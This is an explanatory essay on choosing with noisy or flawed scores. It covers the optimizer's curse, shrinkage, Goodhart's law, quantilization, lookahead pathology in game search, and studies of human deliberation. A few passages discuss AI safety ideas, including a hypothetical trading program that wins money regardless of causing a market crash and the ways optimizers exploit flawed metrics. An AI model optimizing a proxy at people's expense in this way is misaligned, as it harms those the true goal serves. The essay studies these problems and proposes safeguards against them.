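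The calibrated deliberator keeps four-fifths of each visited flat's score but only 1/26 of each new flat's score. To match a visited flat with an adjusted value of 1.38, a new flat would need a score of about 36. She almost never finds one, so the extra flats hardly make a difference to her. This result is the strongest reply to the case for limiting search. The harm came from trusting poor scores, as in the two-flat example. The face-value deliberator could have avoided it by discounting those scores instead of reading less.

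### When some estimates are much less reliable than others

Shrinkage is harder if the renter doesn't know which scores are unreliable. Suppose half of all scores have an error of 0.5 and half have an error of 5, but she can't tell them apart. On average, a flat that scores 1 is then worth 0.62, one that scores 1.8 is worth 0.85, one that scores 3 is worth 0.41, and one that scores 4 is worth 0.19. She should prefer the flat that scores 1.8 to the ones that score higher, because good flats rarely score 4 on an accurate measure, so a score that high is nearly always one of the unreliable ones.

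Denrell and Liu (2012) made this point about people in *Top performers are not the most impressive when extreme performance indicates unreliability*. In one of their models, people go through repeated trials, and each success makes the next more likely. Beyond a certain number of successes, those who have succeeded more often are less skilled on average. Very skilled people are rare, so most of the longest winning streaks belong to moderately skilled people whose early luck made later successes more likely. Denrell and Liu conclude that higher performance indicates more ability only if people can reach it through skill alone.

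Data from Sweden fit the model. The blog post *Keuschnigg et al.: The Plateauing of Cognitive Ability Among Top Earners* describes a 2023 study of about 49,000 men who had taken a cognitive test for military service. Average scores rose with earnings around the age of forty up to about 600,000 kronor (€60,000) a year, then levelled off and dipped slightly at the very top. This is only weak evidence that luck explains the highest incomes, because the test doesn't measure motivation or social skill, and top earners may have more of both.

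Azizzadenesheli, Dang and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Selection with Noisy Observations*, worked out how badly a person can do by taking ratings at face value when choosing. In their model, the chooser sees a rating for each of n boxes and knows how noisy each rating is, but not how the boxes' true values are distributed. The original application was online advertising, where a company estimates how often people will click each ad and has much more data on some ads than on others.

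Suppose there are 1,000 boxes, and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of containing $1,000 and is otherwise empty. Each box's rating is exact, except for about 41 boxes whose ratings are extremely noisy. Someone who ignores the noisily rated boxes and picks the highest-rated of the rest can expect about $617, because she wins whenever any of the rest contains a prize. Someone who picks the highest-rated box overall can expect at most $4, by the paper's bound, because she nearly always picks a noisily rated one. The gap grows without limit as the number of boxes increases.

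A common fix is to subtract from each rating a penalty proportional to that rating's noise. Azizzadenesheli and colleagues prove that this can also fail by an unlimited factor. A small penalty leaves the noisiest boxes on top, while a large one rules out boxes with slightly noisy ratings that are still worth having. Full shrinkage would work, but it requires knowing the distribution of true values, which this chooser doesn't.

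They propose leaving out the noisiest boxes. The chooser doesn't know how much noise is too much, so she picks a fraction at random between 0 and 1, keeps that fraction of the boxes, choosing those with the least noise, and takes the one with the highest rating. If a fraction c of the boxes has low enough noise, she can expect at least c²/20 of what she would get if she could see inside every box. For c = ½, that is only 1/80. This is a worst-case guarantee, though, and the two simpler rules have none. If too few boxes have low noise, even a chooser who knows the distribution may do little better than picking at random.

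Ben-Haim offers a remedy that doesn't use probabilities, a form of *satisficing*, which means settling for an option that meets a set standard instead of seeking the best. The renter sets the lowest value she would accept. She then works out how many times its usual error each flat's score could be off by and still meet that minimum, and picks the flat with the highest number. Suppose her minimum is 0.5. A flat she visited, with a score of 1.5 and a usual error of 0.5, could be off by two times its error. Another flat, with a score of 6 and a usual error of 5, could be off by only 1.1 times its error, so she picks the one she visited. But if her minimum is 1.3, the figures fall to 0.4 and 0.94, and she picks the other flat despite its less reliable score. The rule therefore protects her from unreliable scores only if her standard is modest.

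### Goodhart's law

Systematic errors can be worse than random ones because the renter may not notice them until she searches far enough. *Goodhart's law*, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is usually stated as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes several ways this happens, following a classification by Manheim and Garrabrant.

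In *regressional* Goodhart, the measure and the goal are imperfectly correlated. Someone who picks basketball players by height alone will get players whose skill is less exceptional than their height. This is the optimizer's curse again, and *Embedded Agency* calls it the easiest form of Goodhart to beat ("just use Bayes!").

*Extremal* Goodhart is harder to deal with, because the measure tracks the goal over the usual range but not at the extremes. Suppose the renter gives flats more points the lower the rent. This works well among ordinary listings, since a flat at €1,000 is better than the same flat at €1,200. But a flat at €300 is probably a fraud. She may never see one among eight listings but probably will among 4,000. Her score would look reliable if she checked it against eight ordinary flats, so she wouldn't know to discount it when the fraud appeared. Shrinkage fails here because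 it relies on the score being as reliable at the top as in the middle.

Her original score gave one point for any rent under €1,200, so the fraudulent listing got the same point as a flat at €1,190. This coarseness gave her some protection, because it limited how much one absurd figure could raise a flat's score.

*The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) lists the two remaining forms. In the causal form, someone raises the measure without affecting the goal, because the measure doesn't cause the goal. In the adversarial form, other people game the measure, as a landlord does when he lights a gloomy room for the photographs. The more listings the renter reads, the more exposed she is to such landlords, since they design their listings to score highest.

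### When extreme errors are common

Even without frauds or systematic errors, a higher score doesn't always mean a better option. Azizzadenesheli and colleagues give an example in which each option's score is its value, −1 or 1, plus an error of −10 or 10. An option that scores 9 must be worth −1, which is less than the value of an option that scores −9, which must be worth 1. How score relates to value among the highest scores depends on how common extreme errors are.

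*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) models a measure as the goal plus an error. In this model, Goodhart's law holds only in a very weak form if the errors follow a bell curve. A power law makes extreme values much more common than a bell curve does. If the errors follow a power law and extreme errors are more common than extreme true values, then among the top scorers, those with higher scores tend to be worth less.

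In *When More Selection is Worse*, Denrell, Liu and Le Mens (2017) simulated the same effect in an industry of 50 firms. Half of new firms have a skill of 1 and half have a skill of 0. A firm's performance is its skill plus its luck, which it draws once when it enters the industry. Each period, the worst-performing tenth close and new firms replace them.

When luck was drawn from a bell curve, the share of skilled firms among survivors kept rising. When it was drawn from a Student's t-distribution with one degree of freedom, which produces many extreme values, the share rose at first and then fell back towards a half. In that case, firms that had survived 100 periods were less likely to be skilled than firms that had survived 20.

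A calculation from the same assumptions shows why. The table gives the chance that a new firm is skilled, given its performance.

| Performance | Luck from a bell curve | Luck from the t-distribution |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62% | 67% |
| 2 | 82% | 71% |
| 10 | more than 99.9% | 55% |
| 100 | more than 99.9% | 50.5% |

With the t-distribution, a performance of 100 must come almost entirely from luck, and a skilled firm needs nearly as much luck to reach it as an unskilled one.

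The same thing happens when someone compares more options. If an investor picks the best performer of two new firms, that firm has a 57 per cent chance of being skilled. The chance rises to 63 per cent with five firms, then falls to 61 per cent with ten and 52 per cent with a hundred, even though every firm's performance is equally reliable.

The case for limiting search requires extreme errors to be more common than extreme true values. This may not hold in research, where an extraordinary score may well come from an extraordinary idea. The measure also can't have a low ceiling, because that would stop an extreme error from deciding the choice.

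The error also has to last. When Denrell and colleagues gave firms new luck in every period, the share of skilled firms rose steadily even with the t-distribution, because a firm had to pass many separate tests to survive. A renter who suspects occasional huge errors in her scores should therefore rescore her top few flats using a fresh source, such as a visit, before reading more listings.

Finally, the case for limiting search assumes that the investor takes performance at face value. An investor who knew how luck was distributed would choose a firm with a performance near 1.6, where the chance of skill peaks at 72 per cent, and could only gain from having more firms to consider.

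If the errors are unrelated to true value, even extreme errors here leave the chooser with an average option at worst. She ends up below average only if the errors favour bad options, as the low rent favours the fraud. Many of the mathematical results assume that errors and true values are independent, but *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) offers a formal version of the law without that assumption.

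### Choosing at random from the top

If the renter suspects that something is wrong with the highest scores but doesn't know what, she can decline to take the top-scoring flat. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), developed this idea for AI systems under the name *quantilization*. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) gives the example of a program designed to win money on the stock market, regardless of whether it causes a crash. The plan that wins the most money may be disastrous by any other criterion.

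A quantilizer starts from a base distribution of ordinary actions, such as those a person might take, weighted by how likely the person is to take each one. It ranks the actions by its criterion and picks one at random from the top fraction q. If q is 10 per cent, the expected harm is at most ten times that of picking from the base distribution, whatever the hidden harm turns out to be.

A quantilizer that picks only from the top tenth of the base distribution is at most ten times as likely as the base distribution to pick any given action, so its expected cost is at most ten times as high. In general, a quantilizer that picks from the top fraction q has at most 1/q times the expected cost, or 100 times for the top 1 per cent. Taylor also proved that quantilization is optimal among strategies that limit expected cost in this way.

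Suppose one listing in a thousand is a fraud, and the renter's score is perfect except that it always ranks frauds highest. If she reads 1,000 listings and takes the top one, she picks a fraud 63 per cent of the time, compared with about 1 per cent if she picks at random from the top 100. Even if picking a fraud only left her with an average flat, her expected result would be 1.19 with the top listing and 1.74 with the random pick.

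If there were no frauds, choosing this way would lower the average value of her flat from 3.24, for the best of 1,000, to about 1.75, for a random flat from the top 100. Quantilization protects her against hidden errors, but it usually means passing up the best flat, whether or not there are any errors.

She can get the same protection by reading ten listings instead of a thousand. If she chooses the ten at random and takes the best, she is at most ten times as likely to end up with any given flat as if she had picked one blindly. A quantilizer that uses the top tenth has the same limit. Her chance of picking a fraud is again about 1 per cent, and her expected result is about 1.5. This is the best argument for limiting search when the criterion has unknown faults, because the limit holds whatever those faults are.

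Neither method helps with every kind of weak criterion. The renter has visited ten flats and scores ten others with an error of 5. The top tenth of her twenty flats is two flats, usually both from the badly scored group, so a random pick between them is worth only about 0.3, the same as before. She needs to shrink the noisy scores toward the average or leave those ten flats out.

A quantilizer also depends heavily on its base distribution. A limit of ten times the harm of an ordinary action is reassuring only if ordinary actions are fairly safe, and MIRI notes that the method behaves poorly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected value. It also does badly in repeated games. The limits multiply when the harm depends on a whole series of choices. A holidaymaker who picks at random from the top tenth of countries, then of cities, then of restaurants can be up to 1,000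 times as likely to end up with a particular disastrous combination as someone who picks at random from all the options each time.

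## Does looking further ahead correct errors or amplify them?

Someone with a weak criterion can also try to compensate by looking further ahead. A finished chess game has a known result, so positions closer to the end should be easier to judge. Chess programmers relied on this reasoning for decades, and their programs did play better when they searched further. But around 1980, two researchers independently found that in some games, searching further makes a program's choices worse.

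### How a program looks ahead

The standard method for two-player games is *minimax*. The program works through its own moves, the opponent's replies and so on, down to a fixed depth. It scores the final positions and passes the scores back one move at a time. On its own turns it takes the highest score, and on the opponent's turns it assumes the opponent will choose the lowest.

*Avoiding game-tree pathology in 2-player adversarial search* (Zuckerman, Wilson and Nau, 2018) illustrates this with a small tree. The program has two moves. After the first, the opponent can choose between positions that the program scores at −5 and 2. After the second, the opponent can choose between positions scored at 3 and 1. The opponent would pick the lower score in each case, −5 or 1, so the program plays the second move and expects a score of 1.

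If the program could search to the end of the game, minimax would always find a best move. When the program has to stop earlier, it passes back estimates as if they were true values, which makes it a face-value deliberator. If the position it scores at 1 is really worth −8, it has chosen the worse move.

Searching further ahead can make a choice worse, an effect researchers call *lookahead pathology*. In 1980 Donald Beal built a simple mathematical model to show that scores passed back from a search are more reliable than scores applied directly. The model showed the opposite, a result he called "disappointing", according to Sadikov, Bratko and Kononenko's *Search versus Knowledge*. Dana Nau had independently found the same thing in his 1979 doctoral thesis.

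### Pearl's board-splitting game

Nau (1982), in *An Investigation of the Causes of Pathology in Games*, demonstrated the effect in a game that Judea Pearl had invented for a different purpose. The board is a grid of squares, each randomly assigned a 1 or a 0. One player cuts the board in half vertically and throws one half away. The other does the same to the remainder with a horizontal cut. They take turns until one square is left. If it contains a 1, the player who moved last wins. Otherwise, the opponent wins.

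On a large board, both players have a reasonable chance only if about 38.2 per cent of the squares contain a 1. With one move left, the last player wins if either of two squares contains a 1, and the probability of that is 1 − 0.618² = 0.618. With two moves left, the opponent chooses between two such pairs, so the last player needs a 1 in both pairs, and the probability falls to 0.618² = 0.382. The last player's chance of winning keeps alternating between these two values with each additional move, however large the board is. On a large board, the last player would almost always win if there were more 1s and almost always lose if there were fewer.

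The obvious criterion is to count the 1s, since the half with more of them is more likely to be a win for the last player. Nau calculated how often this criterion leads to the right choice when one half is a win with perfect play and the other is a loss. Fifteen moves from the end, the board has 32,768 squares. A player who looks one move ahead and counts the 1s in each half chooses correctly 58.8 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Looking five moves ahead lowers this to 56.3 per cent, ten to 53.8, and thirteen to 50.1.

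Looking fourteen moves ahead raises it to 100 per cent. The search then reaches boards with only two squares. The last player wins any of these boards that contain a 1, so the count always gives the correct winner.

The criterion becomes much more accurate well before that point. Three moves from the end, a player compares two boards of four squares, and counting the 1s on each gives the correct choice 94.7 per cent of the time. The thirteen-move search also counts the 1s on boards of four squares, but it does no better than guessing.

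About 49 per cent of the four-square boards contain at least two 1s, and about 16 per cent contain at least three. As minimax passes scores back, the share of boards that reach a given score grows with every two moves if it starts above 38.2 per cent and shrinks if it starts below. After twelve moves, about 99.9 per cent of boards have a score of exactly 2. This destroys nearly all the information in the scores, so the two halves almost always tie and the player has to pick one at random.

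### When neighbouring positions are alike

Nau then changed only how he filled the board. In his *incremental game*, each move has a hidden value of 1 or −1, chosen at random. A final square contains a 1 if the values of the moves leading to it add up to more than zero. Positions reached by mostly the same moves therefore tend to have similar prospects. The table compares the two games fourteen moves from the end.

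| Moves searched ahead | Correct choices in Pearl's game | Correct choices in the incremental game |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.1% | 87.7% |
| 4 | 58.0% | 92.2% |
| 8 | 56.2% | 95.9% |
| 12 | 50.1% | 98.1% |
| 13 | 100% | 100% |

Nau suggests that chess and draughts are more like the incremental game, because a strong position usually leads to other strong positions. But comparing the two games doesn't isolate the effect of this property, because counting 1s is also a much better criterion in the incremental game, where it gives the right answer 88 per cent of the time before any deeper search.

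A calculation can keep the quality of the criterion the same. Zuckerman and colleagues consider a program that scores each position only as a win or a loss and is wrong with probability e. It looks one move ahead and has two moves to choose from. Its chance of misjudging the current position is

- e² if both moves win,
- e(1 − e) if one wins and the other loses,
- 1 − (1 − e)² if both lose.

If e is 10 per cent, these are 1, 9 and 19 per cent. Looking ahead therefore corrects errors when the player has a winning move and amplifies them when he doesn't, because one overrated move is enough to make a lost position look won.

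Whether the program gains overall depends on how often each case arises. In Pearl's game, when two moves remain after the current one, both available moves win in 15 per cent of positions and both lose in 38 per cent. Looking one move ahead raises the average error from 10 to 11.7 per cent. Looking two moves ahead, with the opponent's turn added before that move, raises it to 14.1 per cent.

If neighbouring positions always have the same result and half of all positions are won, looking one move ahead leaves the average error at 10 per cent, but looking two moves ahead cuts it to 2.8 per cent. On the player's turn, the program often mistakes lost positions for won ones, but on the opponent's turn such a mistake matters only if the program misjudges both of the opponent's moves. So when neighbouring positions are similar, looking further ahead can correct errors instead of amplifying them,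 even if the evaluation criterion is no better.

Both calculations assume that errors are independent. As Zuckerman and colleagues point out, a criterion that is wrong about one position is likely to be wrong about the positions that follow from it. Until the renter noticed the noise, for example, her score for the main-road flat would be too high in every month she imagined.

### Rival explanations

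Pearl pointed to "traps", moves that end the game early, to explain why chess programs benefit from searching further. A program can judge positions close to a trap very reliably, and a deeper search finds more of them. He doubted that similarity between neighbouring positions explained the benefit, because even a strong position can collapse after one bad move.

*Pathology on Game Trees Revisited, and an Alternative to Minimaxing* (Nau, 1983) reports Pearl's calculations for one class of games. Without early endings, searching deeper made decisions worse unless the criterion's error fell by more than half with each extra move of search. When Pearl added early endings at random, this pathology disappeared.

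Whether looking further ahead helps also depends on how many options players have per turn. In Nau's simulations of Pearl's game with seven moves left, looking five moves ahead instead of one raised the share of correct choices from 76 to 81 per cent when players had two options per turn, but lowered it from 59 to 54 per cent when they had five. In the incremental game with five options, the same increase in depth raised the share from 97 to almost 100 per cent. Nau also proved that under certain conditions, if there are enough options per turn, a deeper search becomes more and more likely to give every option the same score.

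Coarse scores make such ties more likely. Luštrek explains in *Pathology in heuristic search* that minimax eliminates high and low scores as it passes them back. If the criterion has few grades, only two may be left after a few moves. This happens faster with more options per turn, so the criterion then needs more grades.

Luštrek argues that the early models made the wrong assumption about errors. Beal assumed that a program is equally likely at every depth to mistake a win for a loss. Luštrek instead gave positions values on a continuous scale and added errors of the same typical size at every depth. Each move can change the value only by a limited amount, so an even position leads first to other fairly even positions and only later to clear wins and losses.

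Suppose the error in the program's evaluation has a standard deviation of 1 and any value above zero is a win. The program mistakes a position worth 0.5 for a loss 31 per cent of the time, but a position worth 3 only about 0.1 per cent. A deeper search reaches more positions that are clearly won or lost. In Luštrek's model, this advantage outweighs the amplification of errors, even though he didn't build in any similarity between neighbouring positions.

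He also explains how minimax can make scores steadier. If the best move is scored too low, another good move may score higher and bring the result closer to the true value. For two equally good moves whose errors have a standard deviation of 1, the higher score is 0.56 too high on average because of the optimizer's curse, but its standard deviation is only 0.83. The inflation does no harm if it affects every option equally.

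Sadikov and colleagues found this pattern in the chess endgame of king and rook against king. They started with a table that gives the exact number of moves to checkmate in every position, then added random errors to it. Searching further didn't generally make the estimates more accurate, because the optimizer's curse made checkmate look closer than it was. But once they subtracted the average error, the remaining errors fell sharply with deeper search.

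Searching further also improved White's play when the criterion was moderately weak, but it couldn't make up for a very weak one. When the errors in the table had a standard deviation of less than 3 moves, searching further generally brought White closer to perfect play until the improvement levelled off. With a standard deviation of 5 or 20 moves, White didn't play well enough to force checkmate within the required 50 moves.

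These explanations can all be true at once. In simulations for *When is it better not to look ahead?* (Nau, Luštrek and colleagues, 2010), pathology, where looking further ahead leads to worse decisions, was more likely when players had many options per turn, when positions could receive only a few distinct scores, and when neighbouring positions were less alike.

### How common it is in real games

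Nau and colleagues also tested two chess endgames, the African board game kalah and the 8-puzzle, a sliding-tile puzzle. They found some pathology in all of them. According to Zuckerman and colleagues, it affected 5.5 to 9.2 per cent of positions in the chess endgames and 19.7 per cent in the 8-puzzle. Even so, searching further helped overall in the chess endgames.

In kalah, looking further ahead led to worse decisions throughout the game when players had enough options per turn. But to make the experiment easier, the researchers fixed the number of moves, allowed moves that did nothing and removed the extra turns players can normally earn. The result is weak evidence about kalah as people play it.

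Zuckerman and colleagues argue that pathology must occur somewhere in every interesting two-player game. If either player can win, the game must include positions where every move loses, and these are the positions where looking ahead amplifies independent errors. The same search may correct more errors in other positions, so this isn't a reason for a program to search less throughout the game.

### Keeping track of errors

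One possible remedy is to treat each score as a probability of winning rather than an exact value. Nau tested a method of this kind in 1983, based on a suggestion by Pearl. Suppose a player's two moves have winning chances of 60 and 50 per cent. Minimax would pass back 60 per cent. The alternative passes back the chance that at least one of the moves wins. If the two chances are independent, this is 1 − 0.4 × 0.5, or 80 per cent.

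This method avoided pathology in Pearl's game and chose correctly in test positions significantly more often than minimax. However, it won only marginally more games than minimax in a 3,200-game tournament between the two.

*Error Minimizing Minimax* (Wilson, Parker and Nau, 2009) describes a program that estimates the error in each score as it searches. Suppose the program can look two moves ahead and its scores are wrong 10 per cent of the time. After its first move, the opponent has two replies, and both seem to lose. If either score is wrong, the opponent may have a winning reply, so the search has a 19 per cent chance of error. Directly scoring the position before the opponent replies gives the same result with only a 10 per cent chance of error, so the program keeps the direct score.

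After the program's second move, the opponent seems to have one winning reply and one losing reply. The search misjudges this position only 9 per cent of the time, so the program keeps the search result and predicts a win, with a 9.1 per cent chance of error. Relying on the search in both cases would have raised that chance to 17.3 per cent. The program looks further ahead without treating the later judgement as necessarily better.

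Zuckerman and colleagues tested this method on Pearl's game with eleven moves to play and a criterion that was wrong 20 per cent of the time. With a seven-move search, the method made over 20 per cent more correct choices than minimax. It also won more games of the modified kalah at every depth they tested.

These comparisons gave both methods the same search depth but not the same time. Minimax programs can skip many branches that can't affect the result, but the error-tracking program may need those branches to estimate its errors. Given equal time, it might not search as far, and in a game with little pathology it could lose more from that than it gained by tracking errors. The error-tracking program also assumes that errors are independent, which is often untrue of real criteria.

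### Monte Carlo tree search

Many newer programs, including the Go program AlphaGo, use *Monte Carlo tree search*, which passes back averages. The program repeatedly explores forward from the current position, following moves that have done well so far or that it has rarely tried, until it reaches a new position. It scores that position and includes the score in the average for every position along the way. When its computing budget runs out, it plays the move with the highest average. A setting called the exploration constant controls how strongly it favours rarely tried moves.

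Nguyen and Ramanujan (2024), in *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, tested whether Monte-Carlo tree search can also get worse with more search. They created artificial games in which, whenever a player can win, at least one move preserves the win and each of the others loses it with a probability they could set, called the critical rate. They also estimated this rate in chess, using deep Stockfish searches to evaluate positions. About 40 to 50 per cent of the sampled positions had a critical rate above 0.9.

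The search was run on 500 generated games for each combination of settings, with budgets of 10 to 100,000 steps. When the critical rate was 1, more search led to worse choices at every setting tested. At 0.9, this happened mainly when players had many options and the program explored widely. At 0.5, it almost never happened.

Minimax had the same problem in these games, particularly when the critical rate was 0.7 or more. The scores were finely graded, so having more grades isn't always enough to prevent pathology. The results fit the similarity explanation better, because a high critical rate means neighbouring positions often have opposite outcomes.

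Nguyen and Ramanujan also proved that looking further ahead can make Monte Carlo tree search worse even when its criterion is perfect. Suppose the critical rate is 1, each player has two moves, and the program knows exactly whether any position is won or lost. From a winning position, it could score its two moves and pick the one that still wins. If it explores evenly, each move's score also averages in positions further ahead, which differ less between the two moves.

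| Moves beyond the program's choice | Won positions after the right move | Won positions after the wrong move |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% |
| 1 | 100% | 50% |
| 2 | 50% | 25% |
| 3 | 75% | 62.5% |
| 6 | 34.4% | 32.8% |

The gap halves with each further move, while the number of positions doubles. The distant positions therefore dominate the averages, which become almost equal for the two moves. Small chance differences in which positions the program has visited can then decide its choice. This happens because a plain average gives good and bad replies equal weight, whereas a competent player would choose the good ones.

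The theorem's conditions are extreme. The full proof, in the 2022 version of Nguyen and Ramanujan's paper, requires an exploration constant of at least √(N³/(2 log N)), where N is the number of search steps. For 10,000 steps, the constant must exceed 200,000, although the scores only range from 0 to 1. In the experiments, pathology appeared at much lower values of the constant.

These games were all artificial, and Nguyen and Ramanujan leave open whether the same thing happens in practical applications. They found few signs of it in Pearl's game, where minimax does badly. They advise users to check how the quality of a program's choices changes with its search budget before giving it more time.

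### Planning without an opponent

The renter usually has no opponent trying to steer her towards the worst outcome, so Nau's percentages don't apply directly to her. But *Lookahead Pathologies for Single Agent Search* (Bulitko, Li and colleagues, 2003) showed that lookahead pathology can occur without an opponent. It also occurs when programs find routes across maps, where *Lookahead Pathology in Real Time Path Finding* (Luštrek and Bulitko, 2006) calls it "a practical problem".

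Luštrek found that looking further ahead often made programs perform slightly worse on maps from commercial computer games. One reason was that a program searching d steps ahead then took d steps before searching again, so a program that looked less far ahead made cruder plans but revised them more often. The other reason was that the programs learned from experience as they travelled, and this learning worked best with shallow searches.

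Researchers disagree about which errors in the criterion cause the most trouble in these problems. Luštrek's experiments with artificial problems suggest that it is better for a program to underestimate the remaining distance. But Zuckerman and colleagues cite other work in which programs that overestimated it were less prone to pathology, so there is no simple rule about which way a program should err.

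Planning often involves uncertain predictions as well as uncertain scores. *Teamwork under extreme uncertainty* (2022) describes a Pokémon-playing program that, for every turn it looks ahead, has to guess the opponent's choices, the hidden properties of the opponent's Pokémon and the results of random events. Looking too far ahead made the program "delusional", because it planned for a future very different from what happened. It still had to look ahead to some extent, so it needed an intermediate depth. The paper supports its claim that looking too far ahead worsens play by describing the problem, rather than by measuring play at different depths.

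The renter's errors can compound in the same way. Suppose her forecast of what living in a flat will be like in five years depends on five independent guesses, including whether she will keep her job and whether the landlord will sell. If each guess has an 80 per cent chance of being right, all five will be right only about 33 per cent of the time. Imagining a hot night in July, as she did earlier, requires far fewer guesses.

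She can still think about the fifth year, as long as she gives that forecast less weight. She can also choose a twelve-month lease, so that she can plan again after living there.

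## Does more deliberation improve people's choices?

Researchers test whether more thinking helps people choose by asking some participants to think for longer than others, or by distracting some so that they can't think about the choice. The results seem to conflict. In studies where people chose among cars, flats or paintings, those who thought harder sometimes did worse, but chess players generally find better moves when they have more time.

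### Four minutes with four cars

In *On Making the Right Choice*, Dijksterhuis, Bos and colleagues (2006) claimed that people should think consciously about simple choices and leave complicated ones to "unconscious thought", which goes on while their attention is elsewhere. They reasoned that conscious thought follows rules precisely but can handle only a few facts at once.

In their first study, people read about four imaginary cars, each with either 4 or 12 attributes. Three-quarters of the best car's attributes were positive, compared with half for two of the others and a quarter for the worst. Some people then spent four minutes thinking about the cars. The rest spent four minutes solving anagrams, knowing they would have to choose a car afterwards. Those who thought about the cars usually chose well when there were 4 attributes but badly when there were 12. The anagram solvers did about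 equally well in both cases. Each of the four groups had only about 20 people.

The same paper reports two studies of real purchases. Among 49 students, those who had thought more about a simple product were happier with it (a correlation of 0.57), while those who had thought more about a complex one were less happy (−0.56). Shoppers at IKEA and at a Dutch department store showed a similar pattern. But the researchers didn't assign anyone to think more or less about these purchases. A shopper who can't find a sofa she likes may think about it for weeks and still be unhappy with the one she buys, even if the thinking improved her choice.

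The car study also gives every attribute equal weight. Claudia González-Vallejo and colleagues objected to this in 2008, because people may reasonably care more about some attributes than others. A man with a long drive to work might choose a car for its mileage over one with more good points, and the study would count his choice as a mistake.

### The replication

Nieuwenstein, Wierenga and colleagues (2015), in *On making the right choice*, repeated the experiment with 399 students under the conditions that supporters of the theory had found most favourable to it. Students saw 48 facts about four cars or four flats, one every 2.5 seconds. Each student made one choice after thinking and another after a three-minute word puzzle. They picked the best option 58.2 per cent of the time after thinking and 61.9 per cent after the puzzle, a difference that could easily be due to chance. For each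 student's first choice, the figures were 55.6 and 55.2 per cent.

In six earlier experiments by the theory's supporters, distracted people chose the best option 62 per cent of the time and those who deliberated chose it 31 per cent of the time. With four options, guessing would usually give about 25 per cent. The sampling error in the students' first choices is about 10 points either way, so the replication can't rule out a small benefit from distraction, but its results are hard to reconcile with the 31-point benefit in the earlier experiments.

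Nieuwenstein and colleagues also combined 61 results, including their own. Distraction did significantly better in 12, deliberation in 4, and the other 45 showed no significant difference. The results in favour of distraction came from small studies. On average, distraction had an advantage of 0.15 standard deviations, which fell to 0.02 after correcting for small studies that seemed to be missing from the literature. That correction relies on a guess about unpublished results, so the large replication is better evidence. *A critical review and meta-analysis of the unconscious thought effect* (2015), which covers medical decisions by experts and novices, found no significant benefit from unconscious thought either.

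There is therefore no good evidence that distraction leads to better choices than thinking, but thinking didn't lead to better choices in the replication either. Nieuwenstein and colleagues suggest that people had made up their minds while reading the facts. Students who could think for as long as they liked stopped after 23 seconds on average, and they chose about as well as those who had to wait three minutes. The students couldn't look at the facts again, so more time only let them go over what they remembered. The renter can reopen her listings, so an extra three minutes may be more useful to her.

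### Rating the same flat twice

Thinking could also make a criterion noisier. Nordgren and Dijksterhuis (2009), in *The Devil Is in the Deliberation*, tested this by asking people to rate the same things twice, 40 to 50 minutes apart. In one experiment, 90 students rated six imaginary flats on a scale from −25 to 25. The descriptions of three flats gave only location, price and size, while the other three descriptions added six more attributes, such as a terrace or a nearby train station. The researchers told half the students to think hard and find clear reasons, and the other half to go with their gut feeling.

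| | Average change in rating, thinking hard | Average change in rating, gut feeling |
|---|---|---|
| Flats with three attributes | 4.54 | 4.91 |
| Flats with nine attributes | 6.60 | 5.18 |

If the students' real opinions stayed the same and their errors followed a bell curve, the figures for the nine-attribute flats imply random errors with a standard deviation of about 5.8 points with hard thinking and 4.6 points without it. Thinking hard would then have weakened the criterion slightly.

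The researchers found the same pattern with Chinese characters, paintings and jellybeans. In the jellybean experiment, a third group received no instructions about how to think. Their ratings changed by 3.44 points on average, compared with 3.19 for the gut-feeling group and 4.72 for those who thought hard. This suggests that thinking hard made people less consistent, rather than that gut feeling made them more consistent. In another experiment, people who judged Chinese characters by five features were less consistent than those who judged them only by symmetry.

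Most of these differences were barely statistically significant, and the difference in the effect of thinking hard between simple and complex flats was not quite significant. The extra thinking was also brief. In the first session, students who thought hard spent 3.5 seconds on each flat, compared with 2.75 seconds for the others.

Consistent ratings aren't always accurate, so Nordgren and Dijksterhuis also checked accuracy in the painting experiment, which mixed works from New York's Museum of Modern Art with works from Boston's Museum of Bad Art. People who thought hard were not significantly better or worse at telling the two groups of paintings apart.

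In *The downside of deliberating*, Gellene reports that Nordgren advises house-hunters to narrow their choices by rules such as location and price, then trust their first impressions. A 1.4-point difference after less than a second of extra thought is weak support for that advice. The study by Wilson and colleagues described earlier, in which people chose posters after giving reasons, is better evidence that thinking can hurt.

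### Chess players with more time

*The role of intuition and deliberative thinking in experts' superior tactical decision-making* (Moxley, Ericsson and colleagues, 2012) used a chess program to compare the moves players first preferred with the ones they finally chose. The final moves were significantly better for both experts and weaker players, on both easy and hard problems. These were tactical problems with a clear best move, which reward careful calculation more than most positions do. Some players may have mentioned a first move that they wouldn't have played, which would exaggerate the improvement.

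In a 2003 study of real games, Christopher Chabris and Eliot Hearst used a computer to find the mistakes of 23 grandmasters, who made more and larger blunders in rapid games than in classical ones. Gobet (2003), in a reply to their paper titled *Forward search, pattern recognition and visualization in expert chess*, reports that players had less than 30 seconds per move in the rapid games and about three minutes in the classical ones. Comparing real games is more realistic than using a set of problems, but the two kinds of game may have differed in ways other than time, such as how much the players cared about the result.

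Strong players can still do well with much less time. *The Roles of Recognition Processes and Look-Ahead Search* reports that a top grandmaster's performance was only slightly worse when he played about six other grandmasters at once. He already thought of good moves quickly, so extra time helped him less. Extra time doesn't always help less practised players either. In the four-in-a-row game described earlier, people with 20 seconds per move played no better than those with 5.

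Sunde, Zegners and Strittmatter (2026), in *Speed and quality of complex strategic decisions*, seem to contradict the case for more time. They found that faster moves in professional tournaments tended to be better, even after accounting for time pressure, the complexity of the position and how much the possible moves differed in quality. In *Complex decisions* (2026), a press release from his university, LMU, Sunde concludes that someone who thinks longer about an equally difficult decision will make a worse one.

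But players decide when to stop thinking. Suppose half of a player's positions are clear to him, and he immediately finds the best move in 95 per cent of them. In the other half, his first idea is right 50 per cent of the time, and two minutes of thought raises that to 70 per cent. If he thinks only about the unclear positions, his slow moves will be right less often than his fast ones, even though thinking has raised his overall success from 72.5 to 82.5 per cent.

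The computer's measure of difficulty can't fully correct for this, because a position that is easy for one player may confuse another. The press release itself suggests that long thought may reflect how difficult the problem seems to the player. In a chess study described by Silicon Canals, players with more time overall tended to make better moves, but the moves they thought about longest in a game tended to be worse.

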